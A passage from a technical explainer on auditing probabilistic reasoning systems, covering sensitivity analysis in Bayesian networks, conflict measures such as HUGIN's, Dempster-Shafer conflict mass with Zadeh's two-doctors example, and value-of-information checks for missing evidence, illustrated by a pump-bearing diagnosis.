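| High vibration, if sound | 0.10 | −1.71 | 0.356 |
| Metal in the oil, if sound | 0.15 | −1.14 | 0.533 |
| Metal in the oil, if faulty | 0.60 | +0.29 | 0.169 |
| High vibration, if faulty | 0.80 | +0.21 | 0.225 |

The prior affects the conclusion most, followed by the two false-alarm rates. How reliably the tests detect a bad bearing matters much less. An auditor who can ask the workshop only two questions should ask how often these bearings fail and how often a sound one vibrates.

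A slope describes only small changes. Extending the slope of −1.71 in a straight line would put the 0.5 mark at about 0.26 instead of 0.356, because the real curve flattens out. Van der Gaag and Renooij found a more dangerous case in the cancer network. One entry, set at 0.07, is the probability that an ultrasound scan of the neck falsely shows that the cancer has spread. For one patient, the slope was a modest 0.53 at 0.07 but would have been 4.74 at 0.02. An auditor who dismissed this entry for its small slope would have overlooked how much a slight overestimate could affect the conclusion.

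Doctors often act on the most likely stage of the cancer rather than its exact probability. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore also calculated each entry's admissible deviation, which is how far it can move in either direction before the most likely answer changes. The pump's vibration false-alarm rate can rise by 0.256 or fall all the way to zero without changing the answer. For one cancer patient, lowering a CT scan's false-alarm rate of 0.05 by 0.002 changed the most likely stage. No specialist can estimate a probability that finely, so the predicted stage for that patient is close to arbitrary. For another patient, an entry had a steep slope of 2.07 but could rise from 0.02 to 0.17 before the most likely stage changed.

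Auditors also have to redo the ranking for each case. With no patient data entered, 206 of the 932 probabilities influenced the stage. When van der Gaag and Renooij entered the data of 156 real patients, the influential probabilities differed from patient to patient, and for one patient 826 were influential.

### Working backwards from an expected answer

Experts can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong before they know why. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (Chan and Darwiche, 2011) describes a program, SamIam, that starts from the answer the expert expected. It searches every table for a single entry that could be changed to produce that answer, and calculates the smallest change needed. Because the numerator and denominator of the sensitivity function are both linear, the program only has to solve one linear inequality per entry.

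Their example is a small network about a building. Fire causes smoke, and either fire or tampering can set off the alarm. The alarm makes people leave, which may lead to a report that they are leaving. Given smoke and no report, the network puts the probability of fire at 0.25. Chan and Darwiche thought it should be at least 0.5, and SamIam offered five repairs:

| Probability of | Value used | Value needed |
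|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.01 | at least 0.03 |
| Tampering | 0.02 | at least 0.80 |
| Smoke without fire | 0.01 | at most 0.003 |
| People leaving without an alarm | 0.001 | at least 0.923 |
| A report when nobody is leaving | 0.01 | at least 0.776 |

Only the changes to the probabilities of fire and of smoke without fire are sensible, because nobody would believe that people leave a quiet building 92 per cent of the time, or that someone has tampered with four alarms in five. The expert therefore has two numbers to reconsider instead of a whole set of tables.

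Chan and Darwiche also proved that, in any network, changing the odds of an entry for a two-valued variable by some factor changes the odds of any conclusion by at most that factor, up or down. An auditor can apply this limit with a pocket calculator. Suppose the workshop is sure that the odds behind one of the pump's probabilities are right to within a factor of 2. The odds of a fault must then lie between 16/9 and 64/9, so an error in that entry alone cannot take the probability of a fault outside the range 0.64 to 0.88.

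It also shows that probabilities close to 0 or 1 need particular care, because a small change in them can change the odds a lot. Changing 0.01 to 0.003, for example, divides the odds by more than 3. This matters most when the conclusion's probability is somewhere in the middle, since the same change in odds barely moves a probability that is already extreme. Chan and Darwiche think this explains why small errors hardly affected diagnostic networks in some earlier experiments, where the diagnoses had probabilities of 0.9 or more.

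The drawback of working backwards for debugging is that the search takes the network's structure and the evidence as correct, so it always attributes the error to a probability. Suppose an experienced fitter says that 0.78 is too high for the pump and should be 0.5 at most. The search would return the last column of the pump table, and cutting the prior from 0.10 to 0.03 would look like the most modest repair. But if the fitter doubts the figure because they remember a colleague replacing the bearing last week, the prior is fine and the missing input is the maintenance record. Changing the prior would bring the answer for this pump closer to the truth but make it worse for every other pump. It is therefore best to ask whoever supplied the number about a suggested repair before changing it.

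### Explanations in words and scenarios

Many people who could spot a bad input will never read a table of slopes. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, asked people to think aloud about a puzzle. Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, and the cause could be a cold or a cat allergy. He notices paw prints, then hears a small dog bark. The participants almost never used numbers. Some traced each clue's effect from one event to the next, but more compared complete stories about what had happened.

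Henrion and Druzdzel built both habits into a program. Its tracing method keeps only the direction of each effect. For example, barking is evidence of a dog, and the dog helps to explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely. An allergy then becomes less likely too, and a cold more likely. An auditor can question each link separately, but the trace doesn't show whether an effect is large or negligible. The version they describe also works only for yes-or-no variables in networks with at most one path between any two of them.

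For the story method, the program lists the most probable scenarios on each side. When Harry has only sneezed, the main story with a cold involves no cat and has a probability of 0.47. The main story without a cold involves a cat that causes the allergy and has a probability of 0.48. The remaining stories with a cold add 0.06, and the program puts the overall probability of a cold at 0.52. It can also add phrases to the numbers, such as "very unlikely" for 0.08. Henrion and Druzdzel warn that people interpret such phrases differently, and that nuclear safety engineers and physicians, for example, mean quite different things by "uncommon".

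The scenario display begins by stating that a cold or an allergy must have caused the sneezing, so a reader who knows that pepper also causes sneezing can object that the list is incomplete. For the pump, the rival scenario would be that the bearing is sound and both findings are false alarms, with a probability of 0.22. An engineer who read that might well ask what could produce both false alarms at once, but would be unlikely to ask this after seeing only a likelihood ratio of 8.

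The program shortens its lists by grouping improbable stories under one heading. Henrion and Druzdzel suggest that a story ending in death may deserve its own line even if it is improbable. Auditors also have reason to want the full list, because the program picks the stories using the same probabilities they are checking. A wrong probability can put the true story in the group, where an auditor is likely to miss it. Experiments are needed to show whether such explanations help people find faults.

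### Where a ranking misleads

An influential input may be reliable. The vibration reading has more weight than the oil finding, but it may come from a sensor calibrated yesterday. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the vibration reading is reversed, and a 1 in 10 chance that the technician ticked the oil box without taking a sample. A reversed reading makes the answer wrong by 0.69, and a worthless tick makes it wrong by 0.31. Multiplying each error by its chance gives about 0.0007 for the vibration and 0.031 for the oil, so the auditor should check the oil first. These chances are rough guesses, but using rough guesses from the register gives a better ranking than leaving the chances out.

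Redundant inputs can each look unimportant. Suppose the pump has two vibration sensors that always agree, and the network correctly treats the second as a copy of the first. Removing either one leaves the answer at 0.78, but removing both lowers it to 0.31. A leave-one-out test would score each sensor zero, even though a fault in their shared mounting could overturn the conclusion.

Strong independent sources can also make each other look unimportant. Two belief-function sources that each commit 0.9 to "faulty" give a combined belief of 0.99, and removing one leaves 0.90. Each therefore scores only 0.09, less than the 0.15 for the pump's much weaker oil evidence. Xu suggests building a set of important evidence one item at a time, always adding the item that most increases the set's information. That would still miss a pair of exact copies, because adding one gains nothing while the other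 remains outside the set. Removing inputs in groups works better, and the origins recorded in the register show which inputs belong together.

Two errors that would not change the decision separately can also change it together. If the vibration false-alarm rate is really 0.20 instead of 0.10, the probability of a fault is 0.64. It is also 0.64 if the oil false-alarm rate is really 0.30 instead of 0.15. If both rates are wrong, the probability is 0.47, and the engineer should leave the pump alone. The two errors could occur together because one optimistic expert could easily have supplied both figures.

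Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, found a starker case in their fire network. Given smoke and people leaving, the probability of tampering was 2.87 per cent, and they looked for changes that would lower it to 1 per cent. Changing several entries in the alarm's table together could do this, but changing any single entry could not, so testing entries one at a time could make the table look irrelevant when it isn't.

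Searching every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, instead let many probabilities vary at once, each over its own range, and work out how much of the variance in the answer is due to each. They use two measures, known as Sobol indices. The variance component measures what a probability contributes alone, and the total index also includes what it contributes jointly with others:

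variance component = Var[E(answer | x)] / Var(answer)

total index = E[Var(answer | everything except x)] / Var(answer)

In their opening example, the chances of a positive result on two medical tests have slopes of only 0.015 and 0.060, yet raising both chances together makes the probability of disease climb steeply. They then built a network from 30,985 answers to a European survey about the Covid pandemic and varied 55 of its probabilities. The ranking by slope correlated only about 0.5 with the rankings by Sobol index. One of these probabilities had the second-highest slope, 0.168, but Sobol indices of roughly 0.0001, so an auditor who followed the slopes would have wasted an early check on it.

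The calculation took under 15 seconds on average for each of eight networks, so there is little reason to rely on slopes alone. But the analyst has to choose how far each probability might be off. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli gave every entry the same variance and assumed that the errors are independent. Independence fails for the optimistic expert with two false-alarm rates. An auditor who suspects an expert of optimism should change all of that expert's numbers together.

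None of these methods can rank a missing input, because it has no row in the table of weights, no slope and no Sobol index. In the pump example, the missing maintenance record has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, or −3.32 bits, which is larger in magnitude than any weight in the table.

The auditor can still calculate how strong a missing input would have to be to change the conclusion. Chan and Darwiche do this when choosing a smoke detector for the building. With the alarm ringing, the probability of fire is 36.67 per cent, and they want a detector that would raise it to 80 per cent if it also went off. SamIam calculates that a detector with false-positive and false-negative rates of 10.98 per cent would do this, which is equivalent to evidence about the smoke with a likelihood ratio of about 8. For the pump, the total is 1.83 bits, so any new independent finding at least 3.6 times as probable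 for a sound bearing as for a faulty one would bring the probability of a faulty bearing down to 0.5 or below. The auditor can then ask the people who maintain the pump whether they know of anything that strong.

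## Using conflict between inputs to find a wrong one

Two findings can each be plausible alone but unlikely together. An auditor can use such a conflict to find a wrong input without knowing the correct answer. But updating a Bayesian network doesn't reveal the conflict, because it produces a probability for any set of findings that isn't strictly impossible.

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990) illustrate this with a burglar alarm in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (HUGIN is a program for running Bayesian networks). Small earthquakes keep setting off Mr Holmes's alarm, so he installs a seismometer he can read from his office. It shows 0 for no vibration, 1 for small vibrations and 2 for large ones, such as someone walking around the house. One afternoon Dr Watson phones to say that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows 0. A burglar would have produced a 2 with probability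 0.97, and an earthquake a 1 with the same probability, so neither explains both findings. Yet when Holmes enters the findings in the network, the probability of a burglary only falls from 0.50 to 0.38, the figure Kjærulff (2005) gives in *Analyses in Bayesian Networks*, and someone who saw only the 0.38 would take this for an ordinary doubtful case.

### A measure of conflict

Jensen and colleagues compare the probability of getting all the findings together with what it would be if the findings were unrelated:

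conf(x, …, y) = log₂ [ P(x) × … × P(y) / P(x, …, y) ]

Findings with a common cause tend to occur together, so their joint probability is usually larger than the product of their individual probabilities, and the measure is negative. A positive value suggests a conflict. In Kjærulff's version of the example, the alarm has probability 0.55, a seismometer reading of 0 has probability 0.44, and the two together have probability 0.012. The product is 0.242, about twenty times the joint probability, so the measure is about 4.3 bits. Jensen and colleagues report 4.5.

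For the pump, high vibration has probability 0.17, metal in the oil 0.195, and both together 0.0615. The conflict is −0.89, so the findings support each other. If the oil had contained no metal, the conflict would have been +0.33.

HUGIN obtains the joint probability as a by-product of updating. It passes the findings through a tree of small groups of variables, and the conflict splits wherever two streams of findings meet. If x, y and z arrive from one side and u and v from the other, then:

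conf(x, y, z, u, v) = conf(x, y, z) + conf(u, v) + conf(xyz, uv)

The left-hand side is the global conflict. The last term is the local conflict where the streams meet, with each stream treated as a single finding. The split is exact because the joint probability of each stream appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. An auditor can therefore start from a large global value and follow the large terms down the tree to where the findings conflict.

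### A wrong amplitude in MUNIN

Jensen and colleagues tried this on the part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders from electrical recordings, that covers a muscle at the base of the thumb. They asked the model's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings, and to their surprise the global conflict was 23.3. The local values pointed to one group of variables in the tree, where the findings arriving from two other groups looked inconsistent. When they went back to Andreassen, he recognised that he had given them a wrong value for one amplitude, 200 microvolts instead of 540. With the correct value, the global conflict was −1.5, and no value elsewhere in the tree was above zero.

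This is stronger evidence than Davis's demonstration of TEIRESIAS, because nobody had planted the mistake and the person who made it had not noticed it. But it is only one case, and the man who recognised the mistake had built the model. A doctor using MUNIN might have traced the conflict to the same group of variables without seeing which value was wrong.

Two further tests checked how the measure responds to illness. Typical findings from a patient with moderate proximal myopathy, a muscle disease, gave large negative values, so the measure did not falsely indicate an error. Jensen and colleagues then entered the healthy findings together with a diagnosis of myopathy, as if someone had observed the disease directly. The diagnosis was compatible with a couple of these findings but conflicted with the full set. An auditor can check a colleague's proposed diagnosis the same way.

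### How much conflict is too much

A positive conflict value alone is a poor reason to raise an alert. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 1991) gives an example of two nearly independent findings whose conflict is positive 55 per cent of the time but never exceeds 0.03 bits. The paper also shows how to judge larger values.

The product of the separate probabilities is itself a simple model of the findings, one in which they are all independent. Laskey calls it a straw model. Nobody believes it, but it may fit the findings better than the real model does when the real model fails. Let R be the probability of the findings under the straw model divided by their probability under the real one, so that the conflict is log₂ R. If the real model is right, the average of R over all the sets of findings e that could occur is:

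Σ P_real(e) × P_straw(e) / P_real(e) = Σ P_straw(e) ≤ 1

R is never negative. If it reached 2^c in more than a fraction 2^−c of cases, those cases alone would push its average above 1. Therefore:

P(conflict ≥ c) ≤ 2^−c

A conflict of 4.5 bits or more occurs in at most 4.4 per cent of cases that the model describes correctly. For MUNIN's 23.3 bits, the limit is about one in ten million. For the 0.33 bits of the pump with clean oil, it is 79 per cent, so that conflict is no cause for concern. These limits hold for any straw model chosen before the findings are known.

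An auditor can't read the 4.4 per cent as the probability that the model is right, because that probability also depends on how probable the findings are under the alternative and how common the alternative is, as in the Sally Clark case. Suppose one case in a thousand contains a bad reading or lies outside the model, and that the findings in such cases behave as if they were independent. A conflict of 4.5 bits then raises the probability that a case is one of these from 0.1 to only 2.2 per cent. A conflict of 23.3 bits raises the odds to more than 10,000 to 1.

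The surprise index is an older method, which Jensen and colleagues credit to J. D. F. Habbema. It adds up the probabilities of every possible set of findings that is no more probable than the observed one. For Holmes's alarm the index is 3 per cent, and Habbema suggested setting the threshold for concern somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent. The index is easy to interpret but quickly becomes impractical as the number of findings grows, since thirty yes-or-no findings have more than a billion combinations.

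Straw models other than independence are also possible. Kim and Valtorta (1995), in *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, use an invented network for breast and liver cancer that associates a positive breast examination with women and diabetes with men. For a patient with both findings and a positive X-ray, the usual measure is −0.77, which raises no alert. Kim and Valtorta's straw model keeps the diseases and findings but drops age, gender and alcohol, and its conflict value is +0.51. They count this as a success, but a correct model could produce a value that high in up to 70 per cent of cases, so the alert is weak evidence of a fault.

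### Conflict from a rare case

Correct findings can also clash because something unusual has happened. Jensen and colleagues test for this by treating a possible explanation H as one more finding:

conf(findings, H) = conf(findings) − log₂ [ P(H | findings) / P(H) ]

A hypothesis can explain away a conflict if the findings raise the hypothesis's probability by more bits than the conflict contains. Suppose Holmes adds a flood to the network, with a prior probability of 0.001. The ringing alarm and the still seismometer raise this probability by a factor of 49, or 5.6 bits, to about 0.05. The conflict was 4.5 bits, so adding the flood as a finding reduces it to −1.1. A flood is still improbable, but Holmes now knows what to check. He looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, which raises the probability of a flood to 0.84.

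HUGIN can run this test automatically for every variable, but only for explanations that are already in the network. MUNIN's builders had added catch-all states for unknown causes, but Jensen and colleagues found these hard to set up and too local to show a conflict across the whole set of findings. The test can also favour a rare event when the real cause is a bad reading. If the seismometer's cable had come loose, the test would still have favoured a flood, because the two findings would have been the same. Kjærulff notes that the model alone isn't enough to tell whether the data are flawed or the case is one it doesn't cover.

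### From the conflict to the reading

Once a conflict appears, the auditor can retract a finding and recalculate the conflict measure for the rest. This is a leave-one-out test on the conflict instead of the conclusion. *Cautious Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (Jensen, 1995) describes an updating method that makes the test fast. *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) describes a program that automates the search. It removes the reading that is most surprising given all the others, recalculates the conflict, and repeats until the conflict falls below a threshold.

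Nielsen and Jensen tried the method on a Danish coal-fired power plant. The engineers could not list the possible faults or say how each would show up in the sensors, so Nielsen and Jensen built a network that modelled only normal operation, using 9,600 sets of readings. They then analysed two faults before the engineers told them what had happened. In the first, the conflict rose above zero at observation 1136 and stayed there. This matched the timing of the fault well, since a pipe feeding coal into the plant had clogged between observations 1100 and 1144.

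The search was less helpful in locating the fault. It identified the sensor that measures water in the coal as faulty, because the network had no variable for the pipe and treating the water reading as wrong was the best available way to make the remaining readings consistent. An operator who took the result literally would have replaced a working sensor. For the second fault, a broken temperature sensor, the search picked out six readings. The engineers considered four relevant. The other two were set-points, which are target values, not measurements.

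A low total can also hide a fault. The power plant's sensors agree so strongly in normal operation that the conflict averaged about −20 during one normal stretch, so a clash that added 10 would have left the total well below zero. In simulated data from an oil facility with 140 sensors, the total stayed negative even during large leaks. Nielsen and Jensen therefore recommend watching for jumps in the total as well. The large leaks caused clear jumps, but small leaks were much harder to see, and ordinary changes in the power plant's load also caused jumps.

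Other methods test a particular part of the model. *Conflict and Surprise* attaches a rebuttal to each probability table, a condition under which the table no longer applies. For the pump's vibration table, the rebuttal might be a loose sensor that reads "high" half the time whatever the state of the bearing. A high reading together with metal in the oil multiplies the odds of a loose sensor by 1.6, while a high reading with clean oil multiplies them by 3.7, so the auditor has more reason to check the sensor's mounting when the oil is clean.

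*Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) divides the evidence about any variable into two independent parts and compares the conclusions each part supports. If the pump's oil is clean and the auditor starts from even odds, the vibration alone gives a probability of 0.89 for a faulty bearing and the oil alone gives 0.32. The comparison shows that the two findings disagree about the bearing, but not which one is wrong.

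### Conflict mass

Belief functions have their own conflict measure. In the belief-function version of the pump, the vibration and oil evidence together assign 0.85 to "faulty" and leave 0.15 uncommitted. Suppose the missing maintenance record turns up and assigns 0.8 to "not faulty", leaving 0.2 uncommitted.

| | Record: not faulty (0.8) | Record: uncommitted (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Vibration and oil: faulty (0.85)** | empty set, 0.68 | faulty, 0.17 |
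| **Vibration and oil: uncommitted (0.15)** | not faulty, 0.12 | uncommitted, 0.03 |

A bearing cannot be both faulty and not faulty, so 0.68 falls on the empty set and is called the conflict mass. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other masses by 0.32 so that they add up to 1 again, a step called normalisation. Belief in "faulty" becomes 0.17/0.32 = 0.53, belief in "not faulty" becomes 0.38, and the ignorance mass, which was 0.15 before the record arrived, becomes 0.09. The system now looks better informed, although more than two-thirds of the mass was in conflict. An auditor should always ask for the conflict mass as well as the normalised result.

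The auditor can also work out how much the answer depends on how the conflict is resolved. If all of the 0.68 went to "faulty", belief in a fault would be 0.85, and if it all went to "not faulty", belief in a fault would be 0.17. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026) describes a reasoning program that does something similar for several contested statements at once. It resolves each conflict fully one way or the other, recalculates the answer for every combination (1,024 of them for ten contested statements), and reports the lowest and highest results.

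A large conflict mass doesn't always mean that sources disagree, as Martin (2017) explains in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*. If two sources each assign 0.5 to "faulty" and 0.5 to "not faulty", combining them gives a conflict mass of 0.5 even though their assignments are identical. Conflict mass also tends to grow as sources are added, so the same figure is less alarming in a system with thirty sources than in one with three.

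### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to normalisation comes from Lotfi Zadeh. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. They share only the tumour diagnosis, which gets a combined mass of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 is conflict mass. After normalisation, belief in a tumour is 1, even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had given the tumour one chance in a million.

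*A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* reports Shafer's reply that the answer is correct if both doctors are perfectly reliable. The first has ruled out concussion and the second has ruled out meningitis, so only a tumour is left. Real doctors make mistakes, so the analyst should discount both opinions before combining them. The earlier example of two analysts who contradict each other comes from the same paper and uses the same numbers. Its results, restated for the doctors, are as follows.

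| Discount (first, second doctor) | Meningitis | Tumour | Concussion | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1%, 2% | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 29%, 30% | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Even tiny discounts eliminate the tumour diagnosis, but the middle row favours meningitis two to one only because someone judged the second doctor slightly less reliable. The last row looks more sensible, but Shafer wants analysts to set the discounts without looking at what the sources have said, and nobody had a reason to discount the doctors by 30 per cent before they disagreed. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* argues that the disagreement is itself evidence that the reliability figures were too high. It proposes a program that treats reliability and independence as provisional assumptions and re-examines them when conflict becomes strong.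 Its measure of conflict is twice the smaller of the beliefs for and against a hypothesis. For the pump this is 2 × 0.375 = 0.75, so the measure still shows the conflict after normalisation.

Another reply is to keep the conflict mass. Smets leaves it on the empty set and takes it as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the list of possibilities. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares two further rules on a version of Zadeh's example. Yager's rule moves the conflict mass to the whole set, so the result is almost complete ignorance about the diagnosis. Dubois and Prade's rule assigns the product of each pair of conflicting masses to "one or the other", which gives 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion". Either result would be more useful to a doctor than certainty that the patient has a tumour, but neither rule identifies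 the bad input.

Other replies question whether the two opinions should have been combined. Zadeh and Ralescu (1986), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, imagine a table with a row for each individual and a column for each source. Two sources are combinable only if some such table fits both sets of masses and the two entries overlap in every row. The doctors' opinions fail this test, and so does the pump example. If 85 per cent of the rows have "faulty" in one column and 80 per cent have "not faulty" in the other, at least 65 per cent must have both. Analysts often need to combine strong evidence that disagrees, and treating the test as a ban would rule out most such combinations, but it is easy to apply and useful as a warning.

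The R Project's *Zadeh Example* agrees with Rolf Haenni that the problem is how Zadeh's example represents the doctors' opinions. It assumes that the first doctor never considered concussion and the second never considered meningitis, and pools their opinions with "or". This gives meningitis and concussion a plausibility of 0.99 each, and the tumour 0.02. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solved a modified example instead of Zadeh's. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* adds that two equally reliable sources can still conflict, so discounting does not fix the rule.

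For an audit, the zeros matter more than the choice of rule. The first doctor's zero for concussion could mean that the doctor ruled it out or didn't think of it, and the numbers are the same either way. No later evidence can undo a zero under Dempster's rule, so the auditor should ask the doctor which it was.

### Blaming the odd one out

When there is no record of how reliable the sources are, several methods estimate their reliability from how much they conflict. Martin measures how far each source's masses are from those of the others. The distance between two sources is 0 if their masses are identical and 1 if they put all their mass on contradictory answers. The further a source is from the rest, the more the analyst discounts it. In the simplest version, a source's reliability is 1 minus its average distance from the others.

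| Pump source | Average distance from the other two | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Oil | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Maintenance record | 0.71 | 0.29 |

The method identifies the record as the wrong input. Discounting all three sources by these figures reduces belief in "not faulty" from 0.38 to 0.12, while belief in "faulty" barely changes, from 0.53 to 0.50. That would be reasonable if two independent tests contradicted one doubtful document. But if the technician ticked the oil box because of the vibration alarm, the method has counted one sensor twice. Without the oil entry, vibration and the record each get a reliability of 0.25, and the method has no basis for choosing between them. An auditor should therefore trace where each source came from before applying the method.

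Two refinements of the method still have this problem, because both rate a source by how well it fits with other evidence. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) describes a version that also accounts for how confused each source is internally. *Finding a Posterior Domain Probability Distribution by Specifying Nonspecific Evidence* treats the conflict that an item of evidence produces as the degree to which the item is false, and discounts the item by that amount.

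Known outcomes are a better basis for judging a source. Martin notes that an analyst who has them can learn each source's reliability from its past errors. The workshop could compare old vibration readings with what fitters found when they opened the pumps. It might find that the sensor is reliable when a bearing is faulty but unreliable when the bearing is sound. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) describes contextual discounting, which can represent this difference by giving a source a different reliability under each hypothesis.

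### Faults that reduce conflict

Some faults make the findings agree better than they should. The next table compares the conflict in the findings before and after correcting each of the three hidden faults in the Bayesian version of the pump.

| What is really the case | Conflict as displayed | Conflict after correction |
|---|---|---|
| The oil finding merely repeats the vibration report | −0.89 | 0 |
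| The vibration reading was really low | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| A maintenance record with likelihood ratio 0.1 is missing | −0.89 | +0.72 |

None of the three faults would raise an alert, and correcting any of them increases the conflict. The repeated report agrees with the vibration reading because it is based on that reading. The mistyped reading matches the metal in the oil by chance, and the missing record can't conflict with anything until someone enters it. An engineer who adjusted the inputs to minimize conflict would keep all three faults. The MUNIN error was easier to catch because the one wrong value was entered with a full set of correct findings. The pump has only two findings, so a single mistake is enough to make them agree.

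## Finding evidence and possibilities that were left out

An auditor has to compare what the system contains with what it should contain to find the pump's missing maintenance record, because neither sensitivity analysis nor a conflict measure can reveal it. The methods that can help depend on how the input is missing.

| What is absent | In the pump example | Methods that can reach it |
|---|---|---|
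| An observation of a variable in the model | The network has a node for "bearing recently replaced", but nobody has looked at the record | Value of information, same-decision probability |
| A variable or dependence that the model lacks | The network has no such node, or no link between the vibration alarm and the oil entry | Completeness checks on rules, critical questions, defeater search |
| A possibility that the list of states lacks | The pump's impeller is rubbing against the casing, and the bearing is sound | Catch-all states, critical questions, defeater search |

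A hypothesis worded with "not" can include a possibility that the numbers leave out. For example, "not faulty" covers a sound bearing in a pump with a rubbing impeller (the spinning part that moves the liquid). But if the workshop measured its false-alarm rates on healthy pumps, those rates don't cover that case. Suppose that 6 pumps in 100 have a rubbing impeller and a sound bearing, and that each of the two findings has probability 0.9 in those pumps. The joint probability with both findings is 0.048 for a faulty bearing, 0.0486 for a rubbing impeller and 0.0126 for a healthy pump. The probability of a faulty bearing is therefore 0.44, rather than the 0.78 calculated without the rubbing impeller.

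Jensen and colleagues describe a causal network as a closed world. In their example, a program that monitors pregnancy through blood tests includes only the diseases relevant to pregnant women. If the blood comes from a man, the case lies outside the model, and nothing in the network represents that possibility.

### Variables that nobody has observed

Suppose the pump network does have a node for "bearing recently replaced", with probability 0.05 if the bearing is faulty and 0.5 if it is sound. The engineer opens the pump when the probability of a fault is above 0.5. Nobody has checked the record, but the engineer can use the network to calculate how each answer would change the probability of a fault.

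| The record shows | Probability of this answer, given both findings | Probability of a fault afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent replacement | 0.78 × 0.05 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.26 | Leave the pump closed |
| No recent replacement | 0.85 | 0.87 | Open the pump |

The same-decision probability is the probability that the decision would stay the same after further observations. Chen, Choi and Darwiche (2014), in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability*, write it as:

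SDP = Σ [P(d | e, h) ≥ T] × P(h | e)

Here d is the hypothesis, e is the evidence so far, and T is the threshold for acting. The sum runs over every combination h of values for the unobserved variables, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. For the pump, the record would reverse the decision with probability 0.15, so the same-decision probability is 0.85.

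The value of information is the expected reward from deciding after observing a variable, minus the expected reward from deciding now. If opening a sound pump and leaving a faulty one closed each waste £1,000, the expected loss from acting on a probability of 0.78 is about £220. Checking the record first lowers the expected loss to £149, so the check is worthwhile if it costs less than £71. Analysts without cost figures often use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Checking the record should reduce entropy from 0.76 to 0.60 bits on average.

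The distance between a probability and the threshold is a poor substitute for either calculation. Chen, Choi and Darwiche give two versions of a network for detecting intruders, both with a threshold of 0.5. In one, the probability of an intrusion is 0.775, but there is a 22 per cent chance that the remaining sensors would reverse the decision. In the other, the probability is 0.599, but the remaining sensors are too weak to reverse the decision, whatever their readings.

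The unobserved variables can also be the conditions of the sources. In another of their examples, each of two sensors may be truthful, stuck on "positive" or lying. Both read positive, which gives a probability of 0.88, above the decision threshold of 0.6. Learning the sensors' conditions would leave the decision unchanged in only four of the nine possible combinations, but those four are so likely that the same-decision probability is 0.975. An auditor could use this calculation to decide whether to test the sensors.

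Checking variables one at a time can miss a combination that matters. Suppose two further pump tests could each give a result with a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Either result alone would lower the probability of a fault to 0.59, and the engineer would still open the pump. Both together would lower it to 0.36. A test that can't change the decision by itself has no monetary value, so an auditor who ranked the tests separately would skip both. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) looks for the unobserved variables that cannot change the most probable explanation, and notes that such interactions make the smallest relevant set hard to find. The same-decision probability is also hard to compute, although Chen, Choi and Darwiche's exact algorithm handled artificial networks with up to 100 variables.

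The same-decision probability also depends on the threshold, and Renooij's *Same-Decision Probability* studies this relationship in detail. If the threshold is 0.25, the engineer opens the pump and nothing in the record can change that decision, so the same-decision probability is 1. If the threshold is 0.8 and the evidence is the same, the engineer leaves the pump closed for now, but there is an 85 per cent chance that the record would justify opening it, so the same-decision probability is 0.15.

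### Weight, balance and ignorance mass

Suppose the engineer has checked a second pump's maintenance record and run every other test in the network, and the odds of a fault are still 32 to 9. Both pumps have a 0.78 probability of a fault, but the second figure is based on much more complete evidence.

*The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007) traces this distinction to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote about it in 1921. The balance of evidence is how far it favours one side, which is what a probability measures. The weight of evidence is how much good evidence there is. (The weights in bits that add up to the pump's result measure balance, not weight in this sense.) New evidence can lower a probability while increasing the weight behind it. For example, finding the first pump's replacement record would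 add weight but lower the probability of a fault to 0.26.

Belief functions seem to measure weight directly, because Curley expects the ignorance mass to fall as evidence accumulates. If it does, an auditor should be able to treat a large ignorance mass as a sign that evidence is missing.

A high ignorance mass is an unreliable warning that evidence is missing. The first pump's ignorance mass, for example, would be 0.15 whether or not the maintenance office held a relevant record. A high figure may also mean that the existing sources are poor, in which case the auditor needs better readings of the same things rather than new kinds of evidence.

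People can also use ignorance mass to express conflict. Curley gave people one to three pieces of evidence in an imaginary legal case with several suspects and asked them to divide their support among sets of suspects. When the evidence pointed to different suspects, most people continued to support those suspects, but an identifiable minority withdrew support and left more of it uncommitted. Dempster's rule instead lowers ignorance mass, as it did when the conflicting maintenance record cut the pump's from 0.15 to 0.09. The same evidence could therefore lead a person to report more ignorance mass and a program to compute less, even when nothing is missing.

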